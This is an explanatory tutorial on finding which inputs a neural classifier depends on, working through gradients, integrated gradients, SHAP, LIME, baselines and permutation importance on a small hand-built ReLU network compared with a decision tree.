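# Finding which inputs a neural classifier depends on, and comparing the answer with a decision tree

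## What it means for a classifier to depend on an input

A classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers describing one case and returns a class, such as "will default" or "will repay" for a loan applicant. Each number is an input, also called a feature. The data often come as a table. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes such a table as having one observation per row and one variable per column, where each variable has its own type and scale and any two columns can be swapped without losing information. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier using rows whose true class, called the label, is already known. The trained classifier may be right about nearly every new row even if its owner doesn't know which columns it relies on.

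People who don't know which inputs a classifier depends on can miss its mistakes. The textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals treated asthmatic patients earlier and more aggressively, so fewer of them died. The model had no input for treatment. Such shortcuts often leave accuracy unchanged or raise it, so an accuracy test will not find them. A loan applicant may also ask which inputs mattered in order to contest a refusal, and a regulator may ask in order to decide whether to approve a medical device. Scientists usually care more about the subject they are studying than about the model. For example, the researchers who predicted almond yields with a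 random forest (many decision trees combined) wanted to learn how fertiliser affects almonds.

### Networks and trees

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs to produce a score. Training sets the weights in every layer. With two classes, the network predicts the positive class if the score is above a threshold. With more than two, it computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

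A network's weights do not show which inputs matter, even though anyone with access to the network can print them all. A large first-layer weight on an input does not establish that the input matters, because a later layer can cancel the unit it feeds or multiply that unit by zero. A single prediction can also involve millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the same textbook, and no person can follow them all. Seet and colleagues attribute the difficulty to dense connections, which let many inputs affect the output jointly, in combinations that are hard to separate.

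A decision tree is easier to read. It consists of if-then tests, each of which compares one input with a threshold and sends the case down one of two branches, until the case reaches a leaf that assigns it a class. The training algorithm picks tests that separate the classes well. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, gives an example for the iris dataset, which holds four measurements of each flower and three species. The class is 0 if the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, 1 if it is wider than that but at most 1.75 cm, and 2 if it is wider than 1.75 cm. A tree also gives each class a score, which is the share of training cases in the leaf that belong to that class.

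This tree clearly uses petal width and none of the other three measurements. (Trees for many inputs grow large and are harder to read, and *Methods Overview* calls only the simplest models, including very short trees, "entirely interpretable".) In irises, wide petals are also long, so a tree that tested petal length instead would sort the species nearly as well. This leaves open whether petal length matters, since the tree does not use it but a botanist would still call it informative.

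### Three questions in one

"Which inputs matter?" can mean any of the following:

1. If someone changes the input and leaves the others alone, does this model's output change?
2. Does this model's accuracy need the input?
3. Does the input carry information about the label in the world, whatever the model does with it?

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes the senses of relevance precisely by defining when an input is irrelevant in each sense. A model f does not use input j if there is a function g of the other inputs such that f(x) = g(x without x_j) for every possible x. Whether this holds depends only on the model, not on the data or the label.

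A definition based on accuracy also requires the labels. Raskutti and colleagues compare the lowest expected error that a kind of model can reach with and without the input, and they call the input irrelevant when the two are equal. This definition concerns the models one could train rather than the one already trained. ELI5's *Permutation Importance*, a manual page for another Python library, makes a similar distinction about the practical version: deleting a column and retraining shows what may be important within a dataset, which need not be important within a particular trained model. The alternative is to keep the trained model and corrupt the input it receives. Even with retraining, the answer depends on the kind of model being trained. If one input is the square of another, and that square is also the quantity to predict, a linear model needs the squared column but a model that can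 compute the square itself does not.

Information about the label can be defined without reference to any model. An input is informative on its own if knowing it changes the probabilities of the label, and informative given the others if it still changes them once all the other inputs are known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and may want to know which are associated with the disease, or whether measuring a particular one is strictly necessary for the best prediction. If two markers associated with the disease are duplicates, either one is unnecessary given the other. An input can also be informative only in combination with others. For example, if the label is positive when two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone changes the label's probabilities,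 but the two together determine it.

Nor does information amount to causation. Asthma was informative about survival in the hospital data, and giving patients asthma would have saved nobody.

A model can use an input, and in one sense need it, even if the input carries no information about the target. Ewald and colleagues trained such a model on artificial data. Two of its five inputs were near-copies of each other and had nothing to do with the target. The model, which was linear with interaction terms, explained 99.7% of the variance in new cases. It used both copies, because it contained a term equal to 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other. The copies moved together, so this term stayed close to zero and did no harm until the experimenters scrambled one copy, which made the predictions worse. The trained model needed that input in the sense that scrambling it hurt the predictions,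 but a new model trained without either copy would have predicted just as well.

An input can also be informative when the model has no access to it. Attribution methods give each input a number for its share in the score of one case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes forcing an input to a value from observing that value. Forcing an input changes the prediction only if the model uses that input. Observing it can change the expected prediction even if the model doesn't use it, because the value gives information about the other inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example from a US health survey. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among its inputs, so it got no credit when they computed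 attributions by forcing. It did get some credit when they computed them by observing, because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between forcing and observing depends on whether the user needs to understand the model, as a loan applicant facing a bank's model does, or the data, as a biologist looking for relevant genes does. They tried both methods on two tasks. In loan data, they ranked each applicant's inputs and set the top-ranked ones to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking by forcing than with the ranking by observing. This was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the credit that forcing assigns to an input equals the change in score when the input moves to its average, which is exactly what they measured. In a more informative experiment, they used gene measurements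 from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking by observing recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, so it is a poor guide to the others.

Auditors may need both kinds of answer. As Raskutti and colleagues define it, demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. Their version of individual fairness requires that a small change in the attribute alone not change the prediction. A model without a column for sex trivially meets the individual requirement but can still fail demographic parity if other columns act as proxies for sex.

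### One case or all of them, score or label

An input can matter for one case and not for another. Local methods explain single predictions, while global methods describe how a model behaves over a whole dataset. For example, the tree above uses only petal width. If an iris has a petal 0.3 cm wide, widening it to 0.5 cm does not change the tree's answer, and petal width is locally irrelevant for this flower in the formal sense of Raskutti and colleagues. Widening it to 1 cm does change the class. A local claim therefore needs to include the size of the change.

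A global claim about an input's effect has to combine its effects in individual cases, and averaging them can hide the dependence. If a model's output is the product a·b, and b is −1 as often as +1, then raising a increases the output in half the cases and decreases it by the same amount in the other half, so the average effect of a is zero even though a affects the output in every case.

"Output" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the classifier's score or its label. If the threshold is 0 and the score falls from 5 to 1, the score has changed a lot but the label is the same. Someone who wants to overturn a refusal cares about the label. The score is more sensitive, since it can change by amounts too small to change the label.

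### The test classifier

We can illustrate all these distinctions with a classifier small enough to work out by hand, which we call the test classifier. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either −1 or +1. In the data, x1 is −1 and +1 equally often, x2 always equals x1, and a separate fair coin toss sets x3. The label is positive when x1 is +1 and negative otherwise.

The network has three hidden units, with weights set by hand instead of learned:

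- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, −x1 − x2)
- h3 = max(0, x3)

The network computes the score h1 − h2 + 0·h3 and classifies the input as positive when the score is above 0. If x1 + x2 is positive, h1 equals that sum and h2 is 0. If the sum is negative, h1 is 0 and h2 equals the sum with its sign reversed, so subtracting h2 gives the sum back. The score is therefore always x1 + x2. The input x3 affects the hidden layer, where h3 is 1 or 0 depending on the coin, but it doesn't affect the score because h3 has a weight of zero.

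The matching tree has a single split, which labels an input positive if x1 is above 0 and negative otherwise. The table leaves out x3, which doesn't affect either model's output.

| x1 | x2 | Occurs in the data? | Network's score | Network's answer | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | positive | positive |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | negative | negative |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | negative | positive |
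| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | negative | negative |

Both models classify every case in the data correctly, but they are different functions. The network uses x1 and x2 in the same way, while the tree uses only x1. If x1 and x2 are both +1 and we change only x2, the network's score drops from 2 to 0 and its label becomes negative, while the tree's label stays positive. If both are −1, changing only x2 raises the network's score from −2 to 0, but its label stays negative. So the network's score depends on x2 in every case in the data, but its label depends on x2 only in the positive cases.

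The information in the inputs doesn't depend on the model. x1 and x2 each determine the label on their own, so neither adds anything once the other is known, and x3 doesn't help predict it. Raskutti and colleagues give almost the same pair of models as examples. Both have two identical inputs, but one model predicts the average of the two and the other copies just one of them. It is common for equally accurate models to use the inputs differently, and this is called the Rashomon effect.

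The network uses x2 even if x1 and x2 are equal in every case that occurs, because changing x2 alone would change the score, x1 + x2. One might object that 2·x1 describes the score equally well on the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a similar complaint by Aas, Jullum and Løland, that forcing inputs evaluates a model at points that never occur in real data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) also considers two binary inputs that are always equal, with a function that uses only one of them. It distinguishes the property of an object from the number that someone feeds into the program. Even if two properties always occur together in the world, the numbers can be set separately, and the numbers cause the output.

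Their reply is convincing as an account of what a given model uses, since anyone can enter +1 and −1 and see the network classify them as negative. The dependence also matters in practice. If the instrument that records x2 breaks and returns −1 for everyone, the network misclassifies every positive case, while the tree misclassifies none.

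## Scoring inputs with gradients, Shapley values and local models

The common attribution methods (the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME) define an input's share of the score differently, so they can give different results for the same network without any of them being wrong. Here f(x) is the score of a case x, and x_j is its j-th input. The test classifier is f(x) = x1 + x2, and the case to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), with a score of 2.

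The analyst has to decide whether to explain the network's score or its probability. Many two-class networks convert the score s into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is steep around s = 0 and almost flat when s is far from 0. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains the score of a small ReLU network rather than the probability, because one of the SHAP algorithms is more reliable on scores. Gradients are also a problem where the logistic function is almost flat, because the probability's gradient can be close to zero even for inputs that strongly affect the score.

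### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_j, each of which is the rate at which the score rises when x_j rises and the other inputs stay fixed. Software computes all of them with one forward and one backward pass through the network, which takes little compute but requires access to the weights. In the test classifier, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 0), because a small increase in x1 or x2 raises the score by the same amount and x3 has no effect.

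Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the input's value, x_j · ∂f/∂x_j, which turns a rate of change into an amount. Here it also gives (1, 1, 0).

Both methods use the slope at a single point, which can be tiny even if the input matters a great deal. Suppose we multiply the test classifier's score by 5 and convert it into a probability. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 10, the probability is 0.99995, and its derivative with respect to x1 is about 0.0002. Yet moving x1 to −1 would cut the probability to one half. Researchers call this problem saturation.

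Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline b to the case x:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

The point b + α(x − b) lies a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the case. In practice the analyst picks a baseline, divides the line into steps and computes the gradient at each step. The attribution for input j is the average of its gradients multiplied by x_j − b_j. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the saturated example, with a baseline of zero, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x1 and x2 get 0.25 each.

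For the original score of the test classifier, the slopes are 1, 1 and 0 all along the line, so integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 0). These add up to 2, the difference between f(1, 1, 1) and f(0, 0, 0). At the baseline, x1 + x2 is 0, so h1 and h2 are both at the bend of max(0, z), where the slope is undefined. Common software uses a slope of 0 there and returns a gradient of (0, 0, 0). If the first of 50 steps falls on the baseline, x1 and x2 each get 0.98 instead of 1. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which benchmarks attribution methods on tabular data, also takes 50 steps but computes each gradient at the far end of the step, so it never uses the baseline.

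These methods' agreement on the test classifier is unsurprising, because for any linear score with weights w_j, integrated gradients reduces to w_j · (x_j − b_j), which is the same as input times gradient when the baseline b is zero. The methods differ when inputs interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the score x1·x2 at the case (1, 1) as its running example. Input times gradient gives each input 1, for a total of 2, although the score is only 1 above its value at zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input one half.

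### SHAP and its two versions

SHAP borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a game among players who cooperate. The inputs are the players. The payoff v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in the set S are known. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and noting how much v changes when x_j joins. The Shapley value of x_j is the average of this change over all possible orders. With d inputs, this equals

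φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

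A network can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP has to fill them in. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, keeps the known inputs and draws the others from background data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E stands for the average over the background data. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws the missing inputs only from cases that share the known values:

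v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal and conditional SHAP give different expected scores on the test classifier if we know only that x1 is 1. Marginal SHAP draws x2 as −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the expected score is 1. Conditional SHAP sets x2 to 1, because x2 always equals x1 in the data, so the expected score is 2.

| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
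| x1 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2 |

Knowing x3 changes nothing in either column, so x3 gets 0. With marginal SHAP, x1 adds 1 whether it comes before or after x2. With conditional SHAP, x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 1. So both versions give (1, 1, 0).

Marginal and conditional SHAP agree only because the network gives x1 and x2 equal weights. Another network, with the score 2·x1, matches the first on every row of the data. Marginal SHAP gives it (2, 0, 0), but conditional SHAP still gives (1, 1, 0). For any score w1·x1 + w2·x2 on these data, marginal SHAP gives x1 and x2 the values w1 and w2, while conditional SHAP gives both (w1 + w2)/2. Conditional SHAP therefore cannot distinguish a network that uses both inputs from one that ignores x2.

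Marginal SHAP computes attributions by setting input values, while conditional SHAP conditions on observed values. Chen and colleagues, who compared the two on loan and gene data, call marginal SHAP true to the model and conditional SHAP true to the data. In a small example, they explain the score x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the case (1, 1, 1), where the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal SHAP gives (1, 2, 3), which is each weight times the input's distance from its mean. Conditional SHAP gives the same numbers when the inputs are independent, but divides credit between correlated inputs. If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, they get 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

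Credit can also move from one input to another in only one direction. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear score in which x1 determines x2 but not the reverse. Its method fills in x2 from x1 whenever x1 is known, so half of x2's credit under marginal SHAP moves to x1.

Marginal SHAP never credits an input the model ignores, but it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, and a model's owner can exploit this to hide what the model does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial cases that SHAP and LIME generate, so the explanations don't show the discrimination. Conditional SHAP avoids the artificial cases but can credit inputs the model never receives. Chen and colleagues think this can be useful, because conditional SHAP may reveal that a model infers a protected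 attribute from other columns. For genetics research, they suggest avoiding the trade-off between the two methods by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then using marginal SHAP.

The dispute continues, and researchers even disagree about which version is standard. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version but computed the marginal one because it was more tractable. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, use the marginal version by default, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The term "the SHAP value" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst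 names the version. The marginal version is better suited to finding which inputs a given network uses, unless the network's owner has a motive to cheat.

### LIME, and what each method needs

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the network with a simple model that imitates it near one case. It generates many variations of the case, runs the network on each, and gives more weight to the variations that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model g to the network's scores by minimising

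Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the variations, π(z) is the weight for closeness and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are the attributions. The analyst chooses how to generate the variations and how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and both choices can change the result. A wide neighbourhood averages over bends in the network's score that a narrow one would pick up.

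KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm for computing SHAP values, fits the same kind of regression. It creates variations of the case by replacing different subsets of its inputs with background values, and weights them so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if it uses every subset. Three inputs have 8 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so in practice the algorithm samples them.

| Method | Access to the network | What the analyst supplies | Work for one case |
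|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | weights | nothing | one forward and one backward pass |
| Input times gradient | weights | nothing, but zero acts as a baseline | the same |
| Integrated gradients | weights | a baseline | typically 20 to 300 gradients |
| Marginal SHAP | outputs only | background cases | up to 2^d subsets, each filled in from every background case |
| Conditional SHAP | outputs only | an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other | up to 2^d subsets, plus the estimation |
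| LIME | outputs only | a way to generate and weight variations | one model call per variation |

Bilodeau and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on tables with 100 background cases and 500 sampled subsets, which takes 50,000 model evaluations per case if every subset is paired with every background case. They used 20 steps for integrated gradients and 100 variations for LIME. *AGOP-IxG* used 1,000 variations for LIME, and for SHAP it used 200 background cases and a faster algorithm that needs the model's weights. Marginal SHAP, like integrated gradients, allows a check that needs little computation. Its attributions should add up to the case's score minus the average score over the background data. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* leaves this check enabled in the software and treats any failure as a bug, not as numerical noise.

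### Changing the baseline

The baseline defines what the case is compared with. At (1, 1, 1), integrated gradients gives the test classifier these attributions:

| Baseline | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), the average case | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, −1, −1), a negative case | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| (1, −1, 0), a combination that never occurs | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1), the case itself | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

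All four rows are correct. If the baseline has x1 = 1, x1 does not contribute to the difference between the two scores. Only x3's attribution stays the same for every baseline, at zero, because the score does not depend on x3 anywhere. SHAP's attributions depend on its background data in the same way. If three quarters of the background cases are positive, the average score is 1 and marginal SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). If all of them are negative, it gives (2, 2, 0).

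The gradient has no baseline and stays at (1, 1, 0). Input times gradient has an implicit baseline of 0, because it treats an input of 0 as contributing nothing. Its results therefore depend on how the data is coded. If the same data uses 0 in place of −1, an equivalent network has the score 2·u1 + 2·u2 − 2, where u1 and u2 are the recoded inputs. Input times gradient now gives (2, 2, 0) for the positive case and (0, 0, 0) for the negative one, although the negative case still has a score of −2.

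A baseline of zero is a common default but often a poor one. It gives no credit to an input whose value is zero, even if the input's absence decided the prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* studies inputs that are zero about 87% of the time, so it uses the average of 100 training cases as the baseline instead. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that model physical fields, recommends the average for quantities that cannot be zero, such as density.

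The choice of baseline matters more in some tests than in others. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score that is higher when inserting an attribution's top pixels quickly restores the prediction and deleting them quickly destroys it. Standard integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black image as the baseline, 0.27 with an average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *OperatorSHAP* found hardly any difference in faithfulness between the zero and average baselines on two physics datasets. It still warns that different baselines can produce uncorrelated attributions, since equally faithful attributions may answer different questions.

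One remedy is to average integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this method, called expected gradients. In the test classifier's data, half the baselines have x1 = x2 = 1 and give (0, 0, 0), while the other half have x1 = x2 = −1 and give (2, 2, 0), so the average is again (1, 1, 0).

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. Their algorithm searches for boundary points and picks a suitable one for each case. They tested it only on synthetic data. Different boundary points can also give different attributions. The test classifier's boundary contains every point where x1 + x2 = 0, including (0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and using these as baselines gives attributions of (1, 1,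 0) and (0, 2, 0). The result therefore depends heavily on the second criterion, which is used to choose among boundary points.

It is better to choose a baseline that fits the question being asked. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them when it approved others needs approved applicants as the baseline. Someone who wants to know what makes this applicant unusual needs the average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a similar view and counts dependence on the baseline as a fault only if the researcher fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. If the question doesn't suggest a baseline, a sample of real cases seems a sensible default for tabular data. Repeating the analysis with a second baseline will show which conclusions depend on the choice.

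### From single cases to a global ranking

To rank inputs for a whole dataset, researchers usually compute attributions for many cases and average their absolute values, so that positive and negative attributions don't cancel. With a baseline of zero, x1 gets +1 in every positive case of the test classifier and −1 in every negative case, so its signed average is 0 even though the network uses it. The average absolute values for the classifier's inputs are (1, 1, 0). When the baseline is the mean, the signed average is zero for every input of any linear score, because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

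Signs are also easy to misread in single cases. At (−1, −1, −1), x1 gets −1 because its present value puts the score below the baseline's. Raising x1 would still raise the score, since the gradient there is +1. Morasso and colleagues want the sign to show which way a change in the input moves the prediction, because a doctor needs to know whether a larger hippocampus points towards Alzheimer's disease or away from it. Taking absolute values removes that information.

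Taking absolute values also makes noise look like importance. An algorithm that samples subsets may give an unused input +0.02 in one case and −0.02 in the next, so its average absolute value is 0.02 instead of 0. Some studies also rescale the attributions. *AGOP-IxG* divides the absolute attributions in each case by their sum, so they add up to 1. A case whose score is close to the baseline's then influences the ranking as much as one whose score is far from it.

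Scientists often discard the lowest-ranked inputs. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove an input the function depends on, even if that input's average absolute SHAP value is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions and the function varies with both inputs on the ring, yet the marginal SHAP value of the first input is 0 at every point on the ring. This is possible because marginal SHAP also evaluates the function off the ring, where they chose its values so that the terms in the SHAP value cancel.

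Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the table separately before computing SHAP values, which produces combinations of values that the original data lack. They prove that an input with SHAP values of zero on all such combinations has no effect on the function there, and that a small average allows only a small effect. This also holds for KernelSHAP, even when it approximates the true SHAP values poorly. The guarantee applies only to the function being explained, so x2 still gets an average of 1 on the test classifier after shuffling, although a network trained without x2 could be just as accurate.

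Correlated inputs cause a separate problem for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear. For example, networks with the scores 2·x1 and 2·x2 are equally accurate on the test classifier's data, but the first uses only x1 and the second uses only x2. Any ranking that puts one input above the other and stays the same for both networks is therefore wrong about one of them.

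### What an attribution can reveal about nearby cases

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of attribution methods and models, using an attribution to predict how changing an input would change the output can be no better than guessing. People often make such predictions, taking a large positive attribution to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero to mean that changing the input would do nothing.

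Their theorem requires the method to be complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the case's score minus the average score over the baseline. The method must also be linear in their unusual sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function and its own baseline values. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP meet both conditions. The baseline must include some values of the input outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

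A user might apply a rule to the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as whether the score rises or falls as the input increases near the case. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for any such rule and pair of behaviours. A coin toss reaches this limit, since its specificity and sensitivity are both one half.

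An example with a single input t shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the case be t = 0.5. The functions |t|, 1 − |t| and the constant 0.5 each have a score of 0.5 at the case and an average of 0.5 over the baseline, so every complete method must give t an attribution of 0. Yet near the case the first function rises, the second falls and the third is flat. A function that is flat near the case can also give t a nonzero attribution. For example, min(t, 0) is flat for all positive t, but its average is −0.25, so t gets an attribution of 0.25. The general proof combines any behaviour near the case with any attribution by keeping the function fixed there and changing it elsewhere until its average gives the chosen attribution.

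This worst-case result shows that the class contains misleading networks, but not how often training produces one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. They consider the functions a·tⁿ − t, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution at t = 1 has the wrong sign for the slope more than a quarter of the time.

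They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tried to infer from the attributions whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They checked the answers by moving the input up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

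The experiment on the direction of change is weaker evidence than it looks. Its rule predicts that raising an input increases the output if the attribution is above a threshold. As the test classifier shows, this is wrong for any input below its baseline, even if the score is linear. A careful user would correct for this by first dividing the attribution by x_j − b_j. This error may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each input's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no case can be below the minimum. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every rule, including ones that make the correction.

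The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the score is linear. Attributions then reveal the score's behaviour exactly, and the answer (1, 1, 0) for the test classifier still holds. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. The theorem also does not contradict the guarantee of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which needs attributions from many cases. For example, the function |t| gets an attribution of 0 at t = 0.5 but an average absolute attribution of 0.25 over the whole range. Finally, the theorem does not apply to the gradient, which depends only on the function right next to the case and gives the correct answer for a small enough change.

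However, how small is small enough depends on the network and can't be read from the gradient. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it shrinks the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because a tiny change to the function around that point can produce any gradient there and leave the function unchanged elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size. Gradients become informative if the function's slope and curvature are limited, and SHAP becomes informative if the tree is shallow. For example, someone who knows that the test classifier's score is linear can reconstruct the entire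 function from its score of 2 and its gradient of (1, 1, 0) at a single case. An explanation can also become informative if its provider vouches that it holds throughout a region around the case. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations, on their own, would hardly satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

Running the model on the changed cases avoids the impossibility theorem, because the theorem limits only what a user can infer from the attribution. One such query, setting x2 to −1, showed that the test classifier's score depends on x2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries of this kind never report a dependence that doesn't exist, and that they find a real one with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, provided the function's steepness has a known limit. Detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity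 takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten inputs that can all change together by 5% and a function whose output changes no faster than its inputs. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

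## Removing or scrambling inputs and measuring the change

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier depends on an input is to remove the input and measure how much worse the predictions become. Removal methods, also called ablation, do this for a whole dataset. SHAP also removes inputs, but it averages over every subset, while the methods in this section remove one input or one chosen group. These methods differ in what replaces the input and in whether the analyst trains a new model afterwards.

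For a model that stays as it is, they all compute the same difference:

I_j = (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i′)) − (1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i))

Here y_i is the true label of case i, x_i′ is case i with input j replaced, and L is the loss, a penalty for a bad prediction. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, I_j is the drop in accuracy. The n cases should be test cases not used in training. Ewald and colleagues warn that even columns of random noise can look important on training data.

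### Replacing or shuffling one input

Mean replacement sets input j to its average in every case. In the test classifier's data, x1 and x2 both average 0. With x1 at 0, the network's score x1 + x2 becomes x2, which is 1 in positive cases and −1 in negative ones. This is half the original score of 2 or −2, but accuracy stays at 100%. The tree, however, labels every case negative when x1 is 0, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

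The mean has the same drawbacks as any other baseline. It may be a value that no real case has, as 0 is here, and using a single value can hide a dependence. Replacing only x1 or only x2 with its mean does not reduce the network's accuracy. Replacing both makes the score 0 for every case, so the network labels every case negative and gets half of them wrong.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, keeps an input's real values but reassigns them among the cases. The analyst measures accuracy, shuffles column j while leaving the labels and other columns unchanged, and measures accuracy again. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the effect of chance.

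Shuffling x1 gives each case an even chance of getting +1 or −1. Half the positive cases get −1, which makes their score 0. The network classifies a score of 0 as negative, so it gets these cases wrong. Half the negative cases get +1, which also makes their score 0, but they are still classified correctly. The network is therefore wrong on a quarter of all cases, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Shuffling x2 has the same effect because the network treats the two inputs symmetrically. The tree uses only x1, so its accuracy is 50% after shuffling x1 and doesn't change after shuffling x2.

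A drop in accuracy shows whether the trained model's accuracy depends on the input. The change in the score is a better test of whether the output depends on it at all. A network with the score 3·x1 + x2 would lose no accuracy from a shuffle of x2, because x1 always decides the sign, yet its score would change by 2 in half the cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this change, defined as half the average squared change in the output after a free shuffle, and cites a proof that the index is zero only if the model does not depend on the input. In the test network, the index is 1 for x1 and x2, since shuffling either one changes the output by 2 in half the cases, and 0 for x3.

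### Impossible inputs

Shuffling x1 produces the combinations (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) in half the cases. Neither occurs in the data, and the network makes all of its errors on them. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

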